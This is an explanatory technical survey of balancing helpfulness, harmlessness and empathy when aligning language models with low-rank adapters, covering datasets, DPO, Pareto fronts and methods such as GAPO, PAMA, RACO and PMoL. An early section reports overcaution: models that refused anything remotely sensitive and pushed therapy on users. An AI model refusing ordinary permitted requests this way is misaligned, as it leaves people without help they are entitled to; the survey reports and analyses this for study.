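# Balancing multiple alignment preferences in parameter-efficient fine-tuning of language models

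## Competing objectives, low-rank adapters and how a balance is measured

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a pretrained language model so that its responses match what people prefer. Most developers want a model that helps with the task and does no harm, and for some products they also want it to respond with empathy to a person in distress. Each of these qualities is an objective, and improving a model on one often makes it worse on another.

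Parameter-efficient fine-tuning makes the adjustment with less computation than training the whole model. The developer freezes the model's weights, usually billions of them, and trains a small set of added weights, most often a pair of small matrices called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA adapter. In early experiments on competing objectives, researchers trained all of a model's weights. A developer who uses an adapter has to balance the objectives by changing only this small module.

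### Why the objectives compete

Suppose a person writes that they have not slept for three nights since a separation, and asks how many sleeping tablets they can take with a glass of wine. The model could refuse to answer, which does no direct harm but doesn't help, because the person does not learn that combining sedatives with alcohol is dangerous. It could instead offer comfort by saying that three nights without sleep sounds awful and a glass of wine is well earned. That reply sounds kind, but it doesn't answer the question and may put the person in hospital. A plain number of tablets would be the most direct answer and possibly the worst. Most people would want a clear warning against the combination, a suggestion that works better and a word of sympathy, but that reply is harder to produce than the others.

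*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the refusal problem arose at Anthropic, an AI company. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers attribute this to training that pushed too hard on harmlessness. A model can probably score well on a hostile prompt just by replying "I can't answer that", and learning to recognise hostile prompts is easier than learning to be useful. The researchers partly eased the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

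The same team measured the conflict by training scoring models on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of ten percentage points, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture. A scoring model trained on only one quality did far worse than chance at judging the other. Guessing would have given about 50%, so these models had learned to favor the wrong responses. Ready compliance tends to be rated well in the helpfulness data and poorly in the harmlessness data.

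Some of that opposition may come from the data rather than from the qualities themselves. For the harmlessness set, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then chose the more harmful of two replies, which made each conversation more harmful as it went on. The resulting data contain many examples of what a model should avoid and very few of skilful responses to harmful requests, such as explaining why a request is dangerous. Bai and colleagues advise others to have crowdworkers choose the better reply instead.

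Model size also affects the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Raising the weight on harmlessness from one to ten reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Larger models seem better at telling reasonable requests from dangerous ones, which reduces the need to trade one quality for the other. It is unclear whether a small adapter on a large model inherits that advantage. The frozen weights keep the ability to tell requests apart, but the adapter has little room to store two different ways of responding.

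### Three datasets

Most of the experiments start from preference data: prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Three datasets recur.

Bai and colleagues built the HH-RLHF dataset, whose first round holds 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 on helpfulness and only 2,000 on harmlessness, so a developer who pools all the rounds weights helpfulness over harmlessness by about 2.7 to one by default. The labels are also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of the comparisons they checked.

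Each comparison in HH-RLHF judges either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the two halves of the dataset have different prompts. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank the same responses twice, once for each quality. In their example, a user asks how to make methamphetamine, and accurate step-by-step instructions count as both helpful and extremely harmful. The dataset covers 16,851 prompts, with more than 360,000 comparisons for each quality. In the harmlessness ranking, a response that annotators found free of risk in all 14 harm categories always ranks above one they found risky in any category. Agreement between crowdworkers was about 62% for helpfulness and 61% for harmlessness, no better than in HH-RLHF.

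The harmless replies also differ in content. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) notes that many of those in HH-RLHF are refusals, whereas those in BeaverTails are more informative. A model that learns harmlessness from HH-RLHF may therefore learn mostly to refuse, and some of its loss in helpfulness would then be due to the dataset.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later project from Peking University, where BeaverTails also originated, tested whether it helps to keep helpfulness and harmlessness separate. Its dataset contains 44,600 prompts and 166,800 preference comparisons, with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. Annotators judged the two qualities separately for one set of labels and gave a single judgment weighing both for another. The single judgment leaves the balance to the annotators and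 their guidelines.

On a model built from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, training with separate labels produced responses that beat the original model's 87.4% of the time on helpfulness and 94.0% on harmlessness. With single verdicts, the figures were 84.3% and 88.6%. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the training algorithm changed too. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) used the single verdicts, while Safe RLHF, a variant that treats safety as a constraint on helpfulness, used the separate labels.

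### From comparisons to a trained model

A reward model turns comparisons into scores. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y). Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability that a person prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ at

σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the dataset.

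Only differences between scores enter this formula, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Helpfulness and harmlessness scores also don't share a common scale, since each reward model learns from its own comparisons and may spread its scores more widely or narrowly. Objectives can therefore have unequal influence even when their preference weights (non-negative numbers, summing to 1, that express each objective's intended importance) are equal. For this reason, Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, standardize each reward before adding the rewards together.

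Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy in this setting, towards responses with a higher reward. Most versions subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. They maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

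Most of this work uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), samples responses from the policy. It makes a response more probable if its reward exceeds the prediction of a second network, the value model, and less probable if the reward falls short. PPO also clips the ratio between new and old probabilities, so that moving the policy far in a single update doesn't improve the training objective.

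Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model, which is often as large as the policy, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each response by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's mean.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal with neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the penalised goal above. Its best solution has a known form: the ideal policy π gives each response the reference probability π₀(y|x), multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divided by a normalising term Z(x). Solving for the reward gives

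r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and too expensive to estimate in practice. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference:

L = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ), averaged over the dataset.

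The loss falls when the chosen response gains more probability, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. The policy and reference are identical at the first step, so every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and is weighted at half the maximum. Later, a pair counts for less if the policy already ranks it correctly and more if it doesn't. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

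Reinforcement learning can balance several objectives by multiplying each one's reward by a preference weight. Plain DPO has no explicit rewards, so the balance depends on how many preference pairs of each kind go into training, or on a factor applied to each dataset's loss. If a helpfulness pair favours a detailed answer and a harmlessness pair with a similar prompt favours a refusal, the two pairs push the same parameters in opposite directions.

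### Low-rank adapters, experts and routers

In full fine-tuning those pushes can change every weight in the model. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone. Take a single linear layer with weight matrix W₀, which turns an input vector x into W₀x. A LoRA adapter adds a second path through two thin matrices:

h = W₀x + BAx.

The matrix A compresses the input to r numbers, where r is the rank, and B expands them to the full width of the output. Only A and B change during training. B usually starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the adapter. Many versions also multiply BA by a constant α/r, which sets how strongly the adapter acts.

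A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, or 0.8% as many, because A is 16 by 4096 and B is 4096 by 16. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula, which is rank times the sum of input and output width. It also points out that much of the memory saving comes from the optimizer, because common optimizers store two running averages for each trainable weight, and with an adapter they need to store them only for the adapter's weights. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a threefold cut in GPU memory.

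The low rank limits what the adapter can express. For any input, the product BA can shift the layer's output only within the same space of at most r dimensions, here 16 out of 4096. That may be enough for a single change in style, but helpfulness, harmlessness and empathy may compete for those 16 dimensions, which would be a reason to consider a higher rank or a second adapter. A low rank alone does not prove that the objectives compete, since the changes useful for each might overlap.

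QLoRA saves more memory than LoRA by storing the frozen weights at lower numerical precision. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* describes QLoRA's performance as similar to LoRA's.

Because an adapter is small, a developer can keep several over one frozen model, for instance one per objective. Merging them, that is, combining their weights into a single adapter, gives every prompt the same mixture. A mixture of experts keeps the adapters separate and decides the proportions as it runs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *PMoL*, a system that combines LoRA adapters for several preferences, write the layer's output as

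h = W₀x + Σ wᵢEᵢ(x).

Each expert Eᵢ is a LoRA adapter, and the weights wᵢ come from a router, a small network that takes in the model's internal state at that point. The router computes one score per expert and uses the softmax function to convert the scores into non-negative weights that sum to 1. With two experts and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The scores, and therefore the mixture, may change from one word to the next.

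Softmax never gives an expert a weight of exactly zero. The router in *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026), called a gating network, uses entmax instead, so it can switch an expert off entirely.

Preference weights express how much a person cares about each objective, while router weights set how much the model uses each expert for a particular input. They are easy to confuse because both are lists of non-negative numbers that usually sum to 1. A prompt about medication might need a large router weight on the harmlessness expert even if the user cares equally about both objectives.

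### The Pareto front and two ways to pick a point on it

Three hypothetical policies have scores between 0 and 1 for helpfulness and harmlessness, written in that order. Policy A refuses everything and scores (0, 1). Policy B complies with everything and scores (1, 0). Policy C scores (0.4, 0.4).

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of the policies A, B and C dominates another. Compared with C, A is safer but less helpful, and B is more helpful but less safe. If these are the only policies available, all three lie on the Pareto front, the set of attainable score combinations in which no objective can rise without another falling.

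The front does not determine which policy to use. Linear scalarization chooses the policy with the highest weighted sum of the objectives. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, A scores 1 − w, B scores w, and C scores 0.4 whatever the weights. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so either A or B always beats C, even though no policy dominates C. This happens because C lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from A to B, and maximizing a weighted sum finds only points where the front bulges outwards.

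Tchebycheff scalarization instead picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The developer sets a target, normally the best attainable score on each objective, which here is (1, 1). A policy's weighted shortfall on an objective is its distance from the target multiplied by that objective's weight. With equal weights of 0.5, A misses the helpfulness target by a full point, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.5. B has the same shortfall on harmlessness. C misses both targets by 0.6, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.3, and the method picks C.

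| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum, equal weights (higher is better) | Largest weighted shortfall, equal weights (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Tchebycheff scalarization selects C for any helpfulness weight between 0.375 and 0.625, and A or B outside that range, so it can reach all three policies as the weights change. Kong and colleagues report results for both scalarizations. They call the Tchebycheff one a utility, even though smaller values are better in their formula.

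A deployer who cares only about average scores doesn't need C. Sending each prompt to A or B at random, with equal probability, yields (0.5, 0.5) on average, which beats C on both objectives. But half of the prompts would then go to a policy that complies with anything, so a deployer who needs tolerable behaviour on every prompt still needs C.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

Researchers usually compare methods by reducing each method's front to one number, the hypervolume. With two objectives, each policy dominates the rectangle between a chosen reference point and its own scores, and the hypervolume is the area of the union of these rectangles. With three objectives, it is a volume.

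With the reference point at (0, 0), the rectangles for A and B each have a side of length zero, so they add no area. C adds 0.4 × 0.4, which makes the hypervolume of the three policies 0.16. Moving the reference point to (−0.1, −0.1) enlarges C's square to 0.25, and A and B each add a strip of 0.06. The hypervolume of the same three policies is then 0.37, more than twice as large.

The choice of reference point can reverse the ranking of two methods. If one method produced A and B and a rival produced only C, the rival would score higher from (−0.1, −0.1), at 0.25 to 0.21. Moving the reference point to (−0.2, −0.2) would put the first method ahead, at 0.44 to 0.36, because a more distant reference point gives more weight to extreme policies.

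Kong and colleagues set the reference point at −0.1 on every objective, and Karouzos and Aletras use one shared reference point for the methods they compare. Either practice makes hypervolumes comparable within a paper. Besides the reference point, papers usually differ in their reward models and score scaling, and may differ in the number of objectives, so a higher hypervolume in one paper than in another is not evidence of a better method.

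### A balance fixed in training or chosen afterwards

If the developer sets the preference weights before training, by weighting rewards or mixing data, the trained model keeps that balance. A crisis helpline and a tool for crime novelists that need different balances would then require separate training runs. Karouzos and Aletras trained such fixed models for comparison, with one adapter for each of five weightings of two objectives, varying the weight on one objective from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The same spacing would take 15 runs for three objectives and 35 for four.

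A steerable model lets someone set the preference weights after training. The system then mixes its adapters in new proportions, switches to another router or feeds the weights to the adapter as an input. A router alone does not make a model steerable. PMoL's router computes its weights only from the context, so a user who wants more empathy has no setting to change. Kong and colleagues also use routers that depend only on context, but they train a set of them and select the one that best suits the requested preference weights.

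Hypervolume alone is not enough to evaluate a steerable model, because a method can cover a large area even if its control works badly, for example if a higher weight on harmlessness sometimes lowers the harmlessness score. Karouzos and Aletras count such reversals between neighbouring settings. They also measure each objective's span, the gap between the highest and lowest average scores that changing the weights can produce. A fixed model has a single pair of scores on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the test is whether another model that uses similar resources dominates that pair.

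## One adapter trained on mixed helpful and harmless data

The simplest way to balance two objectives is to pool their preference data and train one adapter on the mixture. Researchers at Mila and IBM tried this in 2024 as part of more than 300 experiments for *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*. In the most striking case, training on either helpful or harmless examples alone made a model less toxic, but training on both together made it more toxic than it was before training.

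### How the experiments worked

The researchers used four models with 7 billion parameters each. LLaMA-1 and Mistral-7b are base models, trained only to predict text. Vicuna-v1.3 and Mistral-7b-Instruct are versions of them further trained to follow instructions. All four date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

The researchers trained each model with both DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the chosen responses and ignores the rejected ones. They ran both methods with LoRA and QLoRA, on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. Each run took 700 steps of 16 examples, or 11,200 examples, on a single GPU.

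The helpful and harmless sets for BeaverTails had to be custom-built. The helpful set has 297,394 pairs, and the chosen response in each is the one annotators judged better. The harmless set has 46,625 pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, with the safe response always labeled as chosen. If annotators judged the unsafe response better, the same pair can appear in both sets with opposite labels.

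Three of the tests measure helpfulness. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects, BIG-Bench Hard has 23 difficult tasks, and AlpacaEval measures how often a model's answers to 805 requests beat those of GPT-4. For harmlessness, the researchers gave each model the 1,000 most severe prompts from RealToxicity and had a separate model score the replies. A higher score almost certainly means less toxic text. The researchers don't state this, but they mark the highest scores as the best, and training on harmless data usually raises the score.

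### What mixing did

These are the RealToxicity scores for the two Mistral models after training on BeaverTails:

| Training data | Instruct model, DPO | Instruct model, supervised | Base model, DPO | Base model, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.273 | 1.273 | 1.255 | 1.255 |
| Harmless | 3.520 | 1.981 | −3.701 | 1.863 |
| Helpful | 2.170 | 1.145 | −9.375 | 1.571 |
| Both | −0.025 | 0.991 | −9.419 | 1.239 |

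The mixture has the lowest score in every column. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as 1.239 against 1.255, and the researchers don't report how much the scores varied between seeds, so these gaps could be noise. The fall to −0.025 is much larger.

Mixed training barely changed knowledge and reasoning. With DPO, the instruct model scored 53.1% on MMLU after mixed training, compared with 52.9% after harmless data and 53.5% after helpful data. On BIG-Bench Hard it scored 37.4%, slightly below the 39.2% and 38.2% of the single-objective models. The mixture has no AlpacaEval score, which is a serious gap because AlpacaEval is the only one of the three tests that judges open-ended replies. The results therefore don't show whether the mixed adapter's toxicity came with more helpful replies or whether the adapter was simply worse.

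Mixing can't have caused the Mistral-7b base model's collapse under DPO, because its score fell to −9.375 on helpful data alone. The researchers suggest that a model without instruction tuning is a poor starting point for DPO, because DPO relies on the model itself to represent the reward. But LLaMA-1 is also a base model, and its toxicity score after DPO on BeaverTails was 3.364 with harmless data and 2.098 with helpful data. A lack of instruction tuning therefore isn't enough to explain Mistral-7b's collapse.

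### Whether conflicting examples explain the result

The researchers suggest that the mixture may have scored poorly because the model was trained on conflicting responses to similar prompts. This is plausible given how they built the two sets, but the experiment doesn't test it.

The DPO loss shows what the simplest kind of conflict would do. Suppose the helpful set prefers response a to response b, and the harmless set has the same pair reversed. Write z for β times the difference between the two log-ratios, so that a positive z means the model has moved towards a. With weight w on helpfulness, the pair's total loss is

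−w log σ(z) − (1 − w) log σ(−z),

which is smallest when σ(z) = w. With equal weights, that means z = 0, which is where the model started. The two copies cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair.

Cancellation would therefore leave the model about as toxic as it was before training. It doesn't readily explain why the instruct model became more toxic, since training on either set alone had made it less toxic. Conflicts between similar but not identical prompts could have less predictable effects. The mixture may also have triggered a milder version of whatever happened to the base model. The researchers could have tested the conflict explanation by removing the reversed pairs from the mixture and training again.

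Other features of the design make the result hard to interpret. The researchers don't report the mixture's proportions. If they combined the full datasets, helpful pairs outnumbered harmless ones by more than six to one. If they again trained for 700 steps, the mixed adapter was also trained on fewer examples of each kind than the corresponding single-objective adapter.

The researchers conclude that DPO is more sensitive to mixing than supervised fine-tuning, but they used different adapters for the two methods. The DPO adapters had rank 16 and changed seven matrices in each layer, while the supervised ones had rank 64 and changed only two. The researchers also didn't fully fine-tune a model on the same mixture, so we can't tell whether the adapters' low rank contributed to the loss.

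The choice between LoRA and QLoRA may matter more than the study's summary suggests, although both methods show the same broad trends. After DPO on the helpful set, the instruct model won 19.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons with LoRA and 15.3% with QLoRA. After training on harmless data, the base model's toxicity score was 0.641 with LoRA and −3.701 with QLoRA. The figures for the mixture match the QLoRA runs, and the study reports no mixture results for LoRA.

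### Better data and separate training

The trade-off depended heavily on the dataset. After DPO on HH-RLHF, the instruct model's AlpacaEval win rate was 8.9% with helpful data and 4.7% with harmless data, so choosing harmless data almost halved the rate. With BeaverTails, the rates were 15.3% and 13.0%. The smaller gap fits the difference between the datasets, since a model trained on informative safe answers should learn to refuse less often.

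Supervised training on the harmless half of HH-RLHF made the instruct model more toxic, lowering its score from 1.273 to 0.533. The same training on BeaverTails raised it to 1.981. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* attributes such gaps to data quality. That is probably part of the reason, but the datasets also differ in format. HH-RLHF consists of longer conversations, while BeaverTails has single questions and answers, which are closer to the requests in AlpacaEval.

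Better data did not fix the problems with the mixture, which came from BeaverTails, but training on the two sets separately and then merging the resulting models did. Merging the two DPO-trained instruct models with a method called DARE produced a model that scored 3.717 on toxicity (higher is better) and 15.702% on AlpacaEval. The best scores from the two original models were slightly lower, at 3.520 and 15.299%, and the mixture scored only −0.025 on toxicity.

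The comparison somewhat favours merging, because the merged model drew on two full training runs. Merging also can't repair models that are already broken. Applying the same method to the two DPO-trained base models gave a toxicity score of −8.602. Adding more models didn't always help either. The researchers report the best performance from merging all four versions, supervised and DPO, but this cut the instruct model's AlpacaEval win rate to 9.4%.

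Still, the merged model shows that one set of weights can hold both improvements, so the mixture's failure must be at least partly due to how training combined the two objectives. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to combine them better.

### GAPO: rescaling the gradients

At each step, training computes a gradient for each objective. The gradient has one number per trained weight and gives the direction in which that objective improves fastest. Training on weighted objectives adds the gradients. If they point in partly opposite directions, a step along the sum can improve one objective and worsen the other.

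Multiple-gradient descent, a method from 2012, is designed to find a step that improves both objectives. It uses the shortest weighted average of their gradients. If that average is zero, no direction improves all the objectives at once, and training has reached a Pareto-stationary point. Otherwise, a small step along it improves every objective, normally by the same amount.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO) that equal progress is not always desirable, because an objective that is nearly optimized holds back one that still has far to go. GAPO divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before finding the shortest weighted average of the results.

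Suppose a model has two trained weights, and the gradients are (4, 0) for helpfulness and (0, 1) for harmlessness. Multiple-gradient descent produces the update (0.24, 0.94), which improves both objectives at a rate of 0.94. GAPO with simple division divides each gradient by its length, giving (1, 0) and (0, 1), and produces the update (0.5, 0.5). Helpfulness then improves at a rate of 2 and harmlessness at 0.5. If GAPO instead divides by the squared length, helpfulness improves 16 times as fast as harmlessness.

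Another advantage of simple division is that a reward's scale doesn't affect the direction of the step. A reward with a wider scale produces a longer gradient, but simple division gives every gradient length 1. Multiplying a reward by ten therefore changes the direction only with the squared version.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with PPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, using one reward model for each objective:

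| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, divided by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Both versions of GAPO beat Safe RLHF and multiple-gradient descent on both objectives. The scores come from the same reward models that guided training, so some of the gain may reflect quirks of those models. As a check, GPT-4o judged responses to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 hostile ones. It also rated the simple version of GAPO above Safe RLHF, and well above the squared version.

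Plain GAPO doesn't let the developer prioritize one objective over the other. A variant called P-GAPO does, by scaling each gradient to length 1 and then summing them using the developer's preference weights. It mostly did better than ordinary reward weighting when the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse when they were 0.2 and 0.8. Unlike plain GAPO, P-GAPO doesn't guarantee improvement on both objectives, because a step can harm the less important one when the gradients conflict and the weights are lopsided.

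The training settings for GAPO include no rank or other sign of an adapter, so Li and colleagues probably trained the whole model. Storing a full gradient for each objective would then take a lot of memory, and they calculate the balance from the last layer's gradients alone. An adapter might not need this shortcut, because it has so few trained weights that a developer could store all of its gradients.

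### PAMA: a balance without separate gradients

PAMA, the method in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025), uses PPO's advantages instead of comparing gradients. An advantage is the amount by which a response does better than the value model predicted, and it is negative if the response does worse.

PAMA computes one advantage per objective and sets any negative ones to zero. It then chooses the weights that bring the weighted average of the advantages as close to zero as possible. Since none is negative, that average equals the smallest advantage. If a response has an advantage of 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, PAMA reinforces it with a strength of 0.5. If the harmlessness advantage is −1 instead, PAMA doesn't reinforce the response at all.

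In effect, the model learns only from responses that do better than expected on every objective. This rule is cautious, but it means that training never directly lowers the probability of a harmful response. The developer also can't set preference weights. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but the proof applies to the altered losses, which omit the negative advantages.

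PAMA's main attraction is speed. He and Maghsudi estimate that for ten objectives and ten billion parameters, balancing the gradients takes about a trillion operations, while PAMA needs about ten. These figures cover only the choice of objective weights, not the computation of the model update. The saving would also be smaller for an adapter, which has far fewer trained parameters.

PAMA's largest experiment used a rank-64 adapter on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The objectives were harmlessness and length, so it didn't test helpfulness. PAMA scored 0.44 on harmlessness, ahead of −0.13 for a fixed weighted sum and −0.28 for an approximate form of multiple-gradient descent. But it had the lowest length score, at 3.14 against 5.35 and 9.08. He and Maghsudi describe this as success on both objectives, although their figures show a trade-off, with PAMA's replies being safer but much shorter.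 The experiment used only one seed.

The evidence from a smaller model is better. He and Maghsudi trained the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 to write long, positive film reviews and repeated the training with eight seeds. PAMA beat the weighted sum on both sentiment (2.32 to 1.62) and length (1.42 to 1.23).

### RACO: correcting the weighted update

GAPO and PAMA, as tested, both need reward models and fresh samples from the policy. RACO, from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), is the method closest to the original mixture experiment. It works directly on preference data, with a separate DPO loss for each objective.

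Chen and colleagues also measured how often labels conflict in one of their datasets. It contains 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with quality and brevity as the objectives. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was longer, so the quality and brevity labels conflicted.

RACO starts from the weighted sum of the gradients, g₀, and adds a correction:

g₀ + c‖g₀‖ · u.

Here ‖g₀‖ is the length of g₀, u is a unit vector, and c limits the size of the correction, with 0 ≤ c < 1. With c = 0, RACO is ordinary weighting. RACO finds u by computing the mixture of gradients that most helps whichever objective would otherwise improve least. This step comes from an earlier method, conflict-averse gradient descent.

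On its own, the correction can override the developer's preferences. Chen and colleagues give a small example with two prompts and two completely conflicting objectives, weighted 0.05 and 0.95. The correction gave the objective weighted 0.05 a share of 0.69, and pointed partly against the weighted sum. RACO therefore caps each objective's share at its preference weight. With the share cut to 0.05, the correction pointed almost the same way as the weighted sum.

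After 100 steps, the losses in this example were as follows (lower is better):

| Method | Objective with weight 0.05 | Objective with weight 0.95 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary weighting | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Correction without the cap | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

RACO harmed the minor objective less than ordinary weighting did, but did slightly worse on the major one. The correction without the cap slightly lowered both losses in its first step, but after 100 steps the minor objective was worse than before training with every method.

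RACO did better on real data. When Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the summaries with a weight of 0.8 on quality, every method improved quality, but only RACO also improved brevity. They then trained four versions of Qwen and Gemma, each with 4 billion parameters, on BeaverTails. They had GPT-5.1 compare RACO's responses with those of two other methods, one of them ordinary weighting, and told it to put harmlessness first. RACO won 53% to 77% of the time with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, 47% to 71% with equal weights, and as little as 43% with a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness.

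The closer results are weak evidence either way. Every win rate equals a whole or half number of wins out of 83, which suggests that the evaluation used only about 83 prompts. With so few, chance could easily move a win rate by five percentage points.

RACO's theoretical guarantee is weaker than the experiments might suggest. Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to a point where the weighted loss stops improving, but this is also the goal of ordinary weighting. Any advantage must come from the path training takes, where it stops, or which of several such points it reaches. The proof also assumes gradients computed on the whole dataset, while the experiments used small batches.

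It is unclear how much of this applies to adapters, which the main account of the experiments doesn't mention. RACO's correction depends on finding a direction that helps both objectives. A low-rank adapter can be updated in fewer directions than the whole model, so the correction may have fewer to choose from.

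## PMoL: grouped adapters for helpfulness, harmlessness and empathy

GAPO, PAMA and RACO train a single set of weights and change how the objectives update it. PMoL (Preference Mixture of LoRAs), which Liu and colleagues released in November 2024, instead gives each objective its own group of LoRA adapters and trains a router to mix them. It had a higher average score across helpfulness, harmlessness and empathy than either a single adapter or full fine-tuning. Nearly all of its lead over the single adapter came from harmlessness, and most of that harmlessness gain came from one extra term in the training loss.

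### The router and the empty expert

For each token (a word or part of a word), the router in a PMoL layer computes a score for every LoRA expert and one extra score, and softmax turns these scores into weights. The extra weight belongs to an "empty expert", which adds nothing to the output. If the router gives it a weight of 0.3, the real experts share the remaining 0.7 and change the output less. If it took nearly all the weight, the layer would behave almost as it did before training.

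Liu and colleagues added the empty expert because alignment seems to change few of a model's word choices, so the frozen model needs little correction at most positions. They compared two aligned models with their base models. The aligned model's token was also the base model's first choice 82% of the time for Qwen-7b and 85% of the time for Gemma-2-2b, and it was among the base model's top three choices more than 97% of the time for both.

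### How the grouping loss works

Nothing in this design makes an expert specialise. The router could spread its weight evenly over all the experts, and PMoL would then behave much like one larger adapter. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second term to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO + β L_egs.

L_egs, the "expert group soft loss", compares the router's weights with a target that depends on which dataset the training pair came from. Its coefficient in the total loss, β, is 0.1 in the main experiments.

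Suppose there are six experts: 1 and 2 for helpfulness, 3 and 4 for harmlessness, and 5 and 6 for empathy. The target gives the correct group a total weight equal to a "soft constraint coefficient", 0.8 by default, and divides it evenly within the group. For an empathy pair, the target is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 0.4). The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the router's weights. Experts with a target of zero drop out of the sum, which leaves

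L_egs = 0.4 log(0.4 / w₅) + 0.4 log(0.4 / w₆).

Liu and colleagues also tested a "hard" version with a coefficient of 1, which replaces each 0.4 with 0.5. The two versions give these losses for an empathy pair:

| Weights on experts 5 and 6 | Weight on everything else | Soft loss | Hard loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 and 0.14 (all seven weights equal) | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
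| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.00 |

Both losses move weight into the correct group and even it out within that group. After training, the router no longer has a label for the objective and computes the weights from the text alone.

As the last row of the table shows, the soft loss, like the hard loss, is lowest when the empathy experts take all the weight, even though the soft target seems to leave a fifth of it for other experts. This follows directly from the formula Liu and colleagues print. For any coefficient c, the soft loss equals c times the hard loss plus a constant, c log c, which doesn't affect training, so the coefficient only scales the loss. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this. They explain the soft version's advantage by saying that a stricter loss stops the experts from sharing information on which the objectives don't conflict, but their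 formula doesn't reserve any weight for such sharing.

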